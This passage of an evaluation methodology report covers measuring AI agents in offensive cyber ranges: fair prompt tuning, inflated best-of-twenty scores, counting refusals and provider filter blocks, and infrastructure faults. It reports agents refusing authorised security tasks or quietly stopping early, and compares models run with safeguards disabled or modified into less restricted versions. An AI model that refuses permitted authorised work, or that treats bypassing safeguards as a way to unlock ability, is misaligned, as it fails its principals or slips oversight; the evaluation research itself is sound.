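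Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, let a model rewrite its own prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder 36 puzzles from a contest for high-school students. After each failure, the model read the record of the attempt and revised the task prompt for the next one. The model solved more puzzles this way than with the same number of plain retries, and each revision took only one extra call to the model.

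Wei and colleagues raised the score by more than 40% over a baseline of 58%, using less than $36 of computing. This gain overstates the effect of the prompt because the baseline allowed one attempt per puzzle and the improved score allowed several. The revised prompts were also specific to puzzles the model had just failed. The experiment shows what an attacker could gain by learning from failures if the target can be reset or copied, but it doesn't show how well one fixed prompt would work on a new network.

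None of these studies reliably estimates how many points a tuned prompt would add in a cyber range, so a tester who needs that number will have to measure it.

### Which prompt is fair

Testers disagree about whether every model should get the same prompt. A shared prompt takes little work, is easy to reproduce, and prevents the tester from helping a favourite. But its writer probably improved it by watching a particular model fail, so it may suit that model best.

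Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue for tuning the prompt separately for each model when choosing a model for an application. They tuned prompts automatically for five models from 2024 on eight sets of tasks, none of them about security. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after tuning, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses, averaged 0.23. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a different model ranked first after tuning.

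This is good evidence that tuning can change a ranking, but weaker evidence that the changes are large. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the models were already very good and tuning helped little, yet tau was −0.11. When scores are this close, tiny differences can reorder the models. Sadjoli and colleagues also didn't repeat the tuning, so it is unclear how much the rankings would vary between attempts.

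*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect with six models. When each benchmark used its best-performing prompt, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Smaller open models gained the most, while o3 Mini, which was trained to reason before answering, gained little. A plain shared prompt may therefore exaggerate the lead of models that need less guidance.

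Another option is to use the best prompt known for each model. This is right for estimating the most a model can do, since a clumsy prompt would hide some of its ability. In a ranking, it favours the models that people have spent the most time on, usually popular ones that have been available for a while. It also gives the tester a lot of freedom. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), an earlier study of six models that convert text into numbers for searching found that choosing the prompts adversarially could put any of them in first place.

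Giving each model equal tuning effort is a compromise, but "equal" is hard to define. Twenty prompt variants may cost far more to test on one model than on another, and an engineer who has used Claude every day for a year will write better prompts for Claude. Automatic tuning has its own bias. Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest improvements for all five models, and its suggestions may suit some models better than others. Wei and colleagues avoided this by having the tested model revise its own prompt, but the result also depends on how well the model writes prompts.

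A comparison of models is most informative when it reports each model's score with a shared prompt and again after equal prompt tuning. If the same model wins both times, the conclusion doesn't depend on which method is used. A product test should use the prompt that customers will use, even if a better one exists.

### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

Tuning causes a serious error if the tester chooses the prompt on the same ranges that produce the final score. Suppose a tester writes twenty prompt variants for model A and runs each one ten times on the test ranges. Every variant has a true success rate of 40%, but some will do better than others by luck. On average, the best of the twenty will score 69%, so publishing that score would overstate the success rate by 29 points.

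Suppose model B has a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs it ten times with a single prompt. B will score about 50%, so A will appear to lead by 19 points when it is really 10 points behind. Trying more variants increases the error, and running each one more times reduces it. With 25 runs per variant, the best variant's score would still average 58%, and with 100 runs it would average 49%.

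The winner's score is still inflated when some variants really are better. Suppose the true rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten runs each, the winner would score about 70% on average, but its true rate would be only about 43%. Tuning would appear to add about 30 points when the real gain was about 3.

Fresh runs of the winning prompt on the same ranges would correct for this luck, but they wouldn't reveal a second form of overfitting, in which the prompt comes to include facts about the test. In one AgentCyberRange attack, the agent has to take over a company wiki and find login details stored there, and none of the tested agents searched it thoroughly. A tester who read those failures might add "always search internal wikis for passwords" to the prompt. This would give away a step of the solution in that range, even though it looks like a general instruction.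 The score would rise and stay high in fresh runs, and only a different range would show whether the advice was useful elsewhere.

For example, in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) compared several agents on 17 new puzzles from a university contest. They wrote six prompt variants for Claude Code, with small changes such as a warning about decoy flags, and reported the best one. They mention no variants for the other agents. One of those agents' developers said they told it to "solve the challenge."

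With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code solved 11 puzzles, the rival solved 12 and an agent from New York University solved 7. If every puzzle had a 50% chance of being solved, choosing the best of six equally good prompts would add about 2.6 puzzles on average. The real gain was probably smaller, because some puzzles were so hard or easy that most attempts had the same result. Luck in choosing the prompt therefore probably doesn't explain all of Claude Code's four-puzzle lead over the NYU agent, but the true gap between Claude Code and the rival could easily be more than one puzzle.

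### Tuning on separate ranges

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of ranges and measure the score on another. For a comparison of several models, the steps are:

1. Divide the ranges before tuning starts. Wei and colleagues split 90 puzzles into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. If two ranges share vulnerable software or part of an attack path, put them in the same group. With only eight ranges, a tester might use three for tuning and five for the test.
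2. Fix the target information for every model. The people tuning the prompts may change the instructions and the wording, but they may not add facts about a network.
3. Set a limit on the tuning for each model, for example twenty variants, 100 runs and two days of one person's time. Log every variant and its score, including the failures.
4. Measure the noise by repeating one prompt. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) made 100 runs of each model with the same prompt, target and harness. Even ten runs will show whether a gain of one or two successes means anything.
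5. Try every variant a few times, drop the worst, and spend the remaining runs on the most promising ones. Then choose one and freeze it.
6. Run both the shared prompt and the tuned prompt on the test ranges, with the same number of runs for each. Report both scores, both prompts and the amount of tuning.

If the tuned prompt does worse on the test ranges, the tester should still report that result. Improving the prompt in response would turn the test ranges into tuning ranges, and the tester would then need new test ranges for the final score.

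The main drawback is cost. At $168 a run, the price for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, ten runs of each of twenty prompt variants would cost $33,600 per model. Tuning on shorter ranges is cheaper, but a prompt chosen on them may encourage habits that fail in a long attack, such as giving up on a host too quickly. A tester who can't afford to tune on realistic ranges can publish only the shared-prompt score and state that nobody tuned the prompt for any model.

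## Counting runs that the model refuses or a safeguard blocks

The AgentCyberRange prompt states twice that the work is authorised, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs. Liu and colleagues call this consistent with earlier cyber evaluations and cite *ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks.

A tester has to decide how to count refused and blocked runs, and this decision can affect the score more than the model's skill does. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that in 117 attempts at Cybench puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 and refused 106. Its score is 9.4% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 100% if the tester excludes them.

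### How refusals show in the data

In an open refusal, the model writes that it won't do the task. In one setting, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, one of the models in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, replied every time, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A refusal can also come hundreds of turns into a run, when an agent that has already taken over several machines declines to attack the next one.

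In a safeguard block, the provider's filter stops the request or the answer, and the harness receives a notice instead of the model's text. If the harness doesn't recognise the notice, it may log the run as a technical fault. A tester who repeats faulty runs would then never see the block in the results. A blocked run doesn't measure the model's skill. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because Anthropic's filter stopped all 117 of its runs before it had made a tool call.

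Some refusals are not explicit. The model may declare that it has finished after a few turns, or keep scanning the network and never try an attack. These refusals are the hardest to identify, because a weak agent behaves the same way. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* attributes most failures of two models, Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron Super 120B, to poor general agent skills, including malformed tool calls and stopping too soon.

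GPT-5.6-Luna is a less certain case. Its median run on RangeBench lasted 27 minutes of the hour that Jiang and colleagues allowed, compared with 45 to 49 minutes for the other three models. The model may have refused to continue, or it may only have given up easily. Jiang and colleagues count both refusals and early stops as failures, so the success rate can't separate the two explanations.

Two checks can help show whether a model stopped early out of reluctance. One is to look at where its runs end. Reluctance is a more likely cause if they often stop just before the first exploit and rarely during scanning. The other is to give the model a long, harmless task in the same harness, such as repairing a large program. If it persists with the repair but gives up early on the attack, it is probably avoiding the attack.

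### A detector built on phrases and provider notices

*Beyond Success Rate* detects refusals automatically by checking each message from the model. A message counts as a refusal if it contains text but no tool call and includes a phrase from a list of apologies, statements of inability and references to policy. A content-filter notice from the provider also counts. The harness ends the run at the first refusal it detects and scores whatever the agent has produced by then.

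The paper describes the phrase list as a heuristic. The list misses refusals worded in unexpected ways, refusals that come with a harmless tool call, and quiet early stops. It can also flag runs in which the agent refused nothing. For example, an agent that writes "I was unable to find the flag" may match the list. The harness then ends a run that might have recovered and records an ordinary failure as a refusal.

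These mistakes matter most when the tester drops refused runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and never refuses, but the detector labels 10 of its failures as refusals. Dropping those runs raises the score from 50% to 56%. A missed refusal lowers the score because it stays in the data as a failure.

The paper also defines a refused run differently for its two benchmarks, so their refusal rates aren't comparable. On Cybench, a run counts as refused only if it failed and either its last message matched the list or its log contains a block. On BOTS v1, a set of questions about investigating past attacks, a refusal or block at any point counts, even if the agent later gives the right answer. Claude Fable 5 had refusals in 5 of its 93 BOTS v1 runs and still earned 88.4% of the points.

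A tester can check a detector by having reviewers label a sample of runs without seeing its results. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, did this with 120 runs and two language-model reviewers. The audit supported the study's labels for success and refusal, but agreement was much lower on the finer types of failure in the hardest tasks. Human reviewers would be a stronger check, since two language models may make the same mistakes.

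A low number of tool calls per run is an easily checked sign that a model may be refusing or being blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.4 calls per run on Cybench, compared with 20.6 for GPT-5.5. Refused runs also cost almost nothing, which can make a model look efficient. Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle in the main comparison, at $0.42, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.16.

### What each counting rule estimates

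Jiang and colleagues and *Beyond Success Rate* both count refusals as failures. This gives an all-runs rate, the share of all started runs that succeed, which is the right figure for evaluating a product as sold.

A product score of this kind applies to one date and one type of account. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on 10 July 2026 and 87.2% on 23 July, after the testers' account had passed the first level of OpenAI's Trusted Verification. *Beyond Success Rate* doesn't attribute the whole increase to verification, because the date and perhaps the provider's systems had changed too. Fewer refusals wouldn't explain why, between the same two sets of tests, Sol's score on BOTS v1 fell from 91.4% to 78.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Cybench fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

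Liu and colleagues drop refused runs, so their rate covers only completed runs. Using that rate to estimate the most a model can do requires assuming how the refused runs would have ended.

Dropping runs can help a model's average score but hurt its Pass@3 (Max), which credits a target if any of three attempts succeeds. If Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of its three runs on a range, it had only two chances at each target there, while GPT-5.5 had three.

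AISI tests some models with their safeguards disabled, as it did on Zero Energy. This is the most direct way to measure what a model can do, because the tester observes runs that would otherwise be missing. It requires the provider's cooperation, so most university groups can't repeat the test. It also may not remove every refusal, because refusals learned in training are part of the model and can remain after the provider switches off an external filter. The tester still has to look for these refusals and report how many there are.

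Refusals are real failures for an attacker who has only one model and an ordinary account. If someone can choose between several models, the relevant score is the highest all-runs rate among them, and a model that always refuses does not affect that score.

With milestone scoring, the tester also has to decide how to treat points earned before the refusal. Suppose an agent takes over three of six machines and then refuses to continue. If the tester keeps the points, the run scores 50%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it scores zero. Dropping the run discards the evidence that the agent could take over the first three machines.

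### Bounds on the missing result

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of its runs and succeeds in a share *c* of the others. If it would have succeeded in a share *q* of the refused runs, its success rate without refusals would be

*p* = (1 − *r*)*c* + *rq*.

The tester can measure *r* and *c* but not *q*. If the score is meant to estimate what the model can do, counting refusals as failures assumes that *q* is 0, and dropping them assumes that *q* equals *c*. The tester knows for certain only that *q* lies between 0 and 1, so *p* lies between (1 − *r*)*c* and (1 − *r*)*c* + *r*. This range has width *r*, so more runs won't narrow it if the model keeps refusing at the same rate.

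For Claude Opus 4.7 in AgentCyberRange, *c* is 15.0%, its three-run average with no hints (Level-0). The value of *r* is harder to determine because Liu and colleagues put the same note about 12 excluded runs under the Level-0 results and under the results for all three levels. With eight ranges and three runs on each, there were 24 runs at each hint level. If all 12 excluded runs were at Level-0, the model refused half of its runs there. If the 12 were spread evenly across the three levels, it refused four of 24 at Level-0, or one sixth.

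The table gives the bounds for these two cases and for two others.

| Refusals among the 24 Level-0 runs | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| 4 (12 of 72, evenly spread) | 12.5% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 32.7% |
| 12 (all at Level-0) | 7.5% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored 31.7%. Claude's upper bound is below that if there were four or fewer refusals at Level-0, but not if there were five or more. These bounds weight all runs equally, although some cyber ranges have more targets than others, and they don't account for random variation in both models' scores.

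At least one refusal was probably at Level-0, although the evidence from the published averages is weak. If each of 41 targets had three completed runs, every average would be a multiple of 1/123, or about 0.81 percentage points. The other five models' Level-0 averages are all within 0.02 points of such a multiple. Claude's 15.04% is halfway between two multiples, which could happen if one target had only two completed runs. Claude's averages at the other levels fit the pattern, so they don't suggest that any runs are missing there.

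The other clue suggests that some refusals were at Level-1, where the prompt includes a network map. Claude used only half as many tokens on average at that level as at the other two. Runs that stopped early would lower the average if Liu and colleagues included them in it. But average time was only about a quarter lower, so refusals explain at most part of the drop in tokens.

The upper bounds are also extreme, because they assume that Claude would have captured every target in every refused run. Even if it refused half of its Level-0 runs, it would have needed to capture 48% of the targets in the refused runs to match GPT-5.5 overall. That is more than three times its rate in completed runs, and slightly more than GPT-5.5 captured when the prompt named the weaknesses. GPT-5.5's lead is therefore probably real, though the bounds alone can't prove it.

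Claude's second place is much less secure. If refusals count as failures, four refusals would lower its score to 12.5%, below Qwen-3.7-Max at 13.0%. Twelve would lower it to 7.5% and put it fifth of six.

### When dropping runs is safe

Dropping refused runs is safe only if refusals are unrelated to how hard the task is and how well the run is going.

Suppose a model makes 10 runs on an easy range, where it succeeds 60% of the time, and 10 on a hard one, where it succeeds 10% of the time. Its true average is 35%. If it refuses six of the hard runs and the tester excludes them, the expected score is 6.4 successes in 14 runs, or 46%. If it refuses six of the easy runs instead, the expected score is 24%.

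The tester can correct this error by calculating the success rate for each range separately and averaging the two rates, which gives 35% in both cases. The correction fails if the model refuses every run on one range. It also fails if refusals depend on progress within a range. For example, a model may refuse only after finding a database of customer records, which it never reaches in runs where it gets stuck earlier. Dropping the refused runs would then remove some of the runs that got furthest.

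Long tasks also give a model more opportunities to refuse. If a model has a 1% chance of refusing at each turn, it has an 82% chance of getting through a 20-turn puzzle without refusing, but only a 13% chance of getting through a 200-turn attack. At 0.1% per turn, refusals would still end 39% of runs within 500 turns. Refusals can therefore be rare on puzzles but common in a cyber range, and the runs without a refusal will tend to be the short ones.

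The Cybench results may show this effect. The next table uses the refusal counts in *Beyond Success Rate* to compare the two rules. Each model made 117 runs with a limit of $2.10 per run.

| Model | Refused runs | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refused runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
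| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | No completed runs |

Only one of the completed runs of GPT-5.5, Terra and Sol failed, which is suspiciously few. Sol's 11 successes took at most about 15 tool calls each, so they were probably on short, easy puzzles. Struggling agents also have more turns in which to refuse, because agents stop when they solve a puzzle. Some of the recorded refusals may be agents saying they were stuck, since the detector looks for phrases about inability.

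Sol's later score of 87.2% is another reason to doubt the 100%. If its ability was the same on both dates, it would have solved about 86% of the runs it had refused. This is not a reliable estimate of *q*, because the two sets of runs differ in too many ways. But 86% is much closer to the rate in completed runs than to zero, so dropping Sol's refusals misrepresents its skill much less than counting them as failures.

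### Refusal rates change with the test

A tester can't take *r* from another benchmark, because the same model may almost always refuse in one test and never refuse in another. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* measured refusals by eight models, all running in Codex, on 20 web challenges with five runs per challenge. Automated judges separately assessed whether the agent refused and whether it found the vulnerability.

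In one setting, the agents saw simple test pages under the address of a real public website. In another, they saw realistic pages that were part of a real site.

| Model | Refusals, simple pages | Refusals, realistic pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
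| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

The models' ranking changes as well as the rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were equally strict in the first setting, but GPT-5.2 was by far the strictest in the second. In a third setting, where the agents only had to write a plan for testing a real website, GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time, with a margin of 13 points.

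The paper combines skill and refusals into a utility score, *U* = *P* × (1 − *R*), where *P* is the success rate in a setting used to measure skill and *R* is the refusal rate on the simple pages. This is the earlier formula with *q* set to 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest utility, at 74%, while Claude Opus 4.5 has 13% and GPT-5.2 has zero. The score summarizes practical value reasonably well, but it assumes that refusals are as common on challenges the model can solve as on those it can't. Because *P* and *R* come from different settings, the score also isn't an observed success rate.

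### Comparing a model with a less restricted version

Another way to estimate the effect of refusals is to compare a model with a version of it that refuses less. David and Gervais did this with four official open-weight models and versions of them that outside developers had modified. The models attempted 30 small security tasks, such as locating a flaw in a program or checking that a repair works, with five runs per task.

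| Model | Official version | Less restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 (0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0%) |

David and Gervais recorded no refusals by either version of Gemma 31B, so the 13-point gap between them isn't strong evidence that refusals were hiding the model's ability. Dropping refused runs would have left the gap unchanged. The official version usually read the right file but failed to identify the faulty code, and telling it that the work was authorised didn't help.

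David and Gervais also gave every model ordinary programming tasks. The less restricted Gemma versions did much better on those too, which suggests that the modification changed their general performance, or at least how well they worked in this harness. The modified Llama got worse. Tool-use problems caused 124 of its 150 runs to fail, compared with 35 for the official version.

David and Gervais set four conditions for attributing a gap to safety training:

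- The less restricted version succeeds more often.
- The official version refuses more, or leaves out more security-specific steps.
- The losses occur at steps the security task requires, and general planning or tool problems don't explain them.
- Ordinary programming tasks don't show a similar gap.

The Gemma results don't meet the last condition. They come from fairly small models and short tasks, so they don't show how much refusals matter for the strongest models in a range. But they show that a modified version's score is a poor substitute for *q*. A tester who uses a modified version should at least include harmless control tasks.

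### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filter, while closed models are available only through a provider, which can block requests and change its rules at any time. Open-weight models also rarely refused in several of these tests. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused on Cybench, and Nemotron Super 120B refused 3% of the time on the simple web pages. Counting refusals as failures therefore tends to lower closed models' scores and make open-weight models look closer in skill, or even ahead.

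Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 86.3% of Cybench runs in *Beyond Success Rate*. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol's first result by 77 points if refusals count as failures, but trails it by 14 points if the tester excludes them. It trails Sol's result after account verification by about 1 point, or one run out of 117. The 77-point lead accurately describes what the testers could get from Sol on 10 July and from Kimi K3 on 23 July, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that open-weight models had overtaken closed ones in skill.

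The RangeBench results have the same potential problem. GPT-5.6-Luna, the only closed model, came last with 23.5%, behind Kimi-K3 at 55.7%, GLM-5.2 at 41.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 36.2%. On Cybench, Luna refused 8.5% of its runs before account verification. If it refused the same share on RangeBench and would have completed all of those attacks, its score would rise to 32%, which is still the lowest. But a refusal rate of 13% would make third place uncertain, and refusal rates vary between tests by much more than the difference between 8.5% and 13%. Luna could have matched Kimi-K3 only if it had refused at least 32% of its runs and could have completed nearly all of those.

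Governments make this comparison too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. The chart of results has 95% confidence intervals, but such intervals don't normally cover the bias from counting a closed model's refusals as failures.

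A reader can't judge from such a chart how far an open-weight model is behind without knowing whether each closed model ran with its safeguards on, how often it refused, and how the testers counted those runs. If one provider supplied a version without filters and another didn't, a comparison between their two closed models would also partly measure the difference in access.

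## Handling API errors, interrupted runs and faulty ranges

Even without a refusal from the model or its provider, a run can go wrong because the provider's API goes down, the harness loses the agent's history, or a server in the range stops responding. Counting such a run as the agent's failure makes the score too low. Some faults make the score too high instead, and many faults leave no error message.

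### Where faults occur and how they show

The table lists common faults and their usual effect on the score if the tester doesn't notice them.

| Place | Fault | Sign in the logs | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Rate limit (the provider rejects requests that come too fast) | Repeated error replies and long gaps between turns | Too low |
| API | Timeout or lost connection | A request with no answer, or an answer that breaks off | Too low |
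| API | Expired key or account problem | An authentication error, often at the first request | Too low |
| API | Silent change to the model or how the provider runs it | No error, but answer length, speed or rejected tool calls differ between dates | Either |
| Harness | Valid tool call that the harness fails to run | A command with no output | Too low |
| Harness | Lost context | The agent repeats old scans or searches for a password it already had | Too low |
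| Range | Dead service | Connections fail for the tester as well as the agent | Too low |
| Range | Wrong routing | The agent can't reach a host it should, or reaches one too early | Too low if a path is blocked, too high if one is open |
| Range | Leftovers from an earlier run | A file, account or open connection exists before the agent's first action | Usually too high, but too low if the last agent left something broken |

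The agent's transcript is rarely enough to identify a fault. A failed connection may mean that a service died, that a firewall blocked the agent or that the agent typed the wrong address. The failure may also be part of the test. Liu and colleagues deliberately restart some hosts during a run, and one of their ranges has a defensive program that quarantines files and cuts suspicious connections. A tester needs the range's logs to tell a planned restart or a block from a crash.

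### Checking the range before the first run

RangeFactory, the system behind RangeBench, builds ranges automatically and checks each one in two stages. It first confirms that every machine and service responds and that each machine on the attack path can reach the next. An agent with instructions for each exploit then attempts the whole attack, and Jiang and colleagues keep the range only if the agent succeeds.

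The guided attack finds many problems that the connection tests miss. Of 200 candidate ranges, 190 passed the first stage. The guided agent completed 89 of them on its first attempt and another 31 after a second program diagnosed what went wrong. The remaining 70 looked healthy, but nobody had shown they could be solved. In such a range, an exploit may need the victim's machine to connect back to the attacker when the network's rules block this, or it may need a tool that the captured machine lacks.

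Suppose a tester had used all 190 ranges and 70 of them were impossible. A model that solves 55.7% of working ranges, as Kimi-K3 did on RangeBench, would score 35.2%. One that solves 41.2%, like GLM-5.2, would score 26.0%. The order would stay the same, but both scores would understate the models' ability, and the gap between them would shrink from 14.5 points to 9.2.

Some ranges that fail the guided attack are solvable, though. Kimi-K3 retried 150 of the ranges that the original agent had failed to complete, and completed 12. The check therefore removes a few hard but working ranges along with the broken ones, which probably makes the benchmark slightly easier. It also misses some faults. In an audit of 150 accepted ranges, four no longer reproduced the original behaviour of a vulnerability.

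Files left over from earlier runs need a separate check. In AgentCyberRange, a host counts as captured once a named file appears on it, so a leftover file would give the next agent a point it had not earned. The benchmark's software cleans up after each run, and a tester can confirm the cleanup worked by searching every host for those files before the next agent starts.

### When the agent breaks the range

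An agent can cause a fault itself. Its exploit may crash the service it was meant to take over, or its password guesses may lock the only account that leads further into the network. In the logs, this can look the same as a server that failed on its own.

Rerunning every broken range would reward agents that crash their targets. Suppose model A succeeds in 40% of its runs, crashes the target in 20% and fails in the other 40%. If the tester repeats each crashed run until one finishes without a crash, A will score 50%, because 40 of every 80 runs without a crash succeed. Model B never crashes the target and succeeds in 45% of its runs. B would rank below A, although it succeeds more often per attempt.

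To find out why a service failed, the tester can repeat the agent's last actions on several fresh copies of the range and leave other copies untouched. If the untouched copies also fail, the range is at fault. If an exploit reliably crashes the service, the tester should normally score the run as a failure, since a real attacker would also have crashed the service and perhaps alerted an administrator.

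It is harder to decide what to do when a harmless action, such as an ordinary scan, crashes the service. A real server would probably survive, so the tester should repair the range and rerun every model on it. If a real company would restart the service automatically, the range should too. If the tester can't reproduce the crash, they can report the score both with and without that run. When Jiang and colleagues can't explain a failure while building a range, they classify it as "unresolved" and reject the range.

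A crash can also cause a success to go uncounted. AgentCyberRange's verifier looks for the proof files at intervals, so an agent could capture a host, write the file and then crash the host before the next check. Examining the crashed machine's disk would show whether the agent deserves the point.

### Retry, rerun or count as a failure

RangeBench has a fixed rule for runs that go wrong:

- If the API has a brief error, the harness sends the request again and the run continues.
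- If the range or other infrastructure interrupts the run, the testers discard it and start again with an agent that remembers nothing of the earlier attempt.
- If the model refuses, stops early, misses the objective or uses up its 300 turns or one hour, the run counts as a failure.

After a short API error, retrying is better than restarting the run because the agent keeps its progress. But the harness should resend only the request to the model. If the model's command has already run and only its output is missing, running the command again could lock an account or start a second copy of an attack.

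Retries also take time. Jiang and colleagues apply their one-hour limit to the agent's execution time, but their reported times may also include API delays and harness overhead, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have a median time of 63.7 minutes on the largest networks despite the limit. Limiting only execution time reduces the penalty for a slow API, which can otherwise stop an agent before it has used its turns.

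A rule for repeating runs affected by API errors has to apply to successful runs as well as failed ones. If a quarter of all runs have a harmless API error and the true success rate is 40%, repeating only the affected runs that failed raises the measured rate to 46%. The simplest protection is to have someone classify the fault before seeing whether the run succeeded.

Faults were uncommon in the 5,740 records that Jiang and colleagues collected for a separate set of attack transcripts. They removed 73 runs interrupted by faults in the range, 48 incomplete records and 78 duplicates that their own retries had created. Giving every run a unique number would prevent an automatic retry from entering the same result twice.

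The share of records removed was higher when Kimi-K3 had less information. It was 3.5% for unguided runs in which the model knew the vulnerabilities, 4.6% for those in which it had only a network map, and 5.7% for those in which it had neither. Agents with less information may run longer and so be more likely to encounter a fault, but these figures include the duplicates, so they are weak evidence for that. The removed records could hardly have changed the main result. The success rate among runs with the most information was 55.7%, and it would be 53.7% if all the removed runs had failed and 57.3% if all had succeeded.

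### Recording why each run ended

Testers need to know why each run ended before they can apply such a rule. CAGE, the software that runs AgentCyberRange, records authentication failures, timeouts and exhausted turn limits, which helps Liu and colleagues separate agent failures from infrastructure failures.

CAGE also places a relay between the harness and the model's API. The relay records each request and response with its time, token count and any error message. Because the relay sits outside the harness, its records have the same format for Codex, Claude Code and the other harnesses, and they don't depend on what each program prints. A viewer lets the tester filter runs by status, then open one and compare the agent's steps with the verifier's evidence.

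A run's final status can still leave out an earlier fault. If a server dies at turn 100 and the agent keeps trying to reach it until the limit at turn 500, the status will show only that the agent ran out of turns. The same is true if the harness loses the agent's history but keeps running. Testers can catch dead servers by checking every service throughout the run, from a machine the agent can't affect, and saving the results with the transcript.

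Liu and colleagues score only completed runs for models with unstable APIs, as they do for refusals, but they don't say how many runs they lost to API errors. Apart from Claude Opus 4.7's average without hints, the published range averages at every hint level fit three completed runs on each of 41 targets, so either few runs were lost or the researchers replaced most of those that were.

### Model versions and silent changes

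A provider can update a model, change its default settings or add a filter without causing an error. If this happens during an experiment, the score combines results from two different systems. If it happens after publication, other testers may be unable to reproduce the result.

AgentCyberRange's configuration table is useful here because it gives the exact model name and API for each agent.

| Model | Name in the configuration table | API | Dated version? |
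|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | claude-opus-4-7 | Anthropic | No |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | qwen3.7-max | Alibaba Bailian | No |
| GLM-5.1 | zai-org/GLM-5.1 | BigModel | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | No |
| Kimi-2.6 | moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6 | Kimi Coding | No |

Only GPT-5.5's name includes a date. A reader can't tell from an undated name alone whether the provider kept it tied to one version or changed the model. The names for GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi refer to openly published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which another tester can check more easily than a closed model with an undated name.

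Two providers may run the same model weights differently. One may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, allow a shorter history or interpret tool calls differently. A date in the model's name doesn't rule out these differences. The tester should therefore record the provider, settings and test dates along with the model's name.

A change in the score is a poor way to detect these problems. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Cybench fell 7 points in July 2026. A change by the provider could explain the fall, but so could chance, because with 117 runs in each set of tests the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points.

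Tokens per answer, response time and the share of rejected tool calls are more sensitive, because every run provides hundreds of measurements. The tester can give the model the same few puzzles every day and compare these figures from day to day. A sudden shift shows which runs to examine or repeat, though not whether the model became better or worse at attacking networks. Alternating between models during the experiment also makes an outage or heavy afternoon traffic less likely to affect only one of them.

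### Infrastructure noise

Scores can also vary because of the computers that run the test. This infrastructure noise can occur without a crash. If the server is short of memory, a scan may take twice as long, or the operating system may kill a program that the agent needs.

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with 32 processor cores and 247 GiB of memory. If a tester ran ten copies of a 20-host range at once on such a server, each simulated host would have about 1.2 GiB on average, which is tight for many large business applications. With two copies, each host would have about 6 GiB. Server load would confound a comparison between a model tested on a quiet server and one tested on a crowded server, even if both had the same prompt, tools and turn limit.

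Shortages can also affect some agents more than others. An agent that cracks passwords or compiles its own exploit needs more computing power than one that mainly sends web requests. Giving every run the same memory and processor time makes the conditions equal, but a small allowance will still hold back the more demanding agent. A tester can measure the effect by repeating one model's runs on the same range with two allowances. Reporting the hardware helps others reproduce the test. Jiang and colleagues did not record theirs, and they treat their times only as a rough measure of cost.

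### The Zero Energy results

AISI's results from December 2026 include an interrupted run and a fault in the range. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The range simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its corporate, management and research systems are in three separate Windows domains, and its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that blocks attacks on individual machines.

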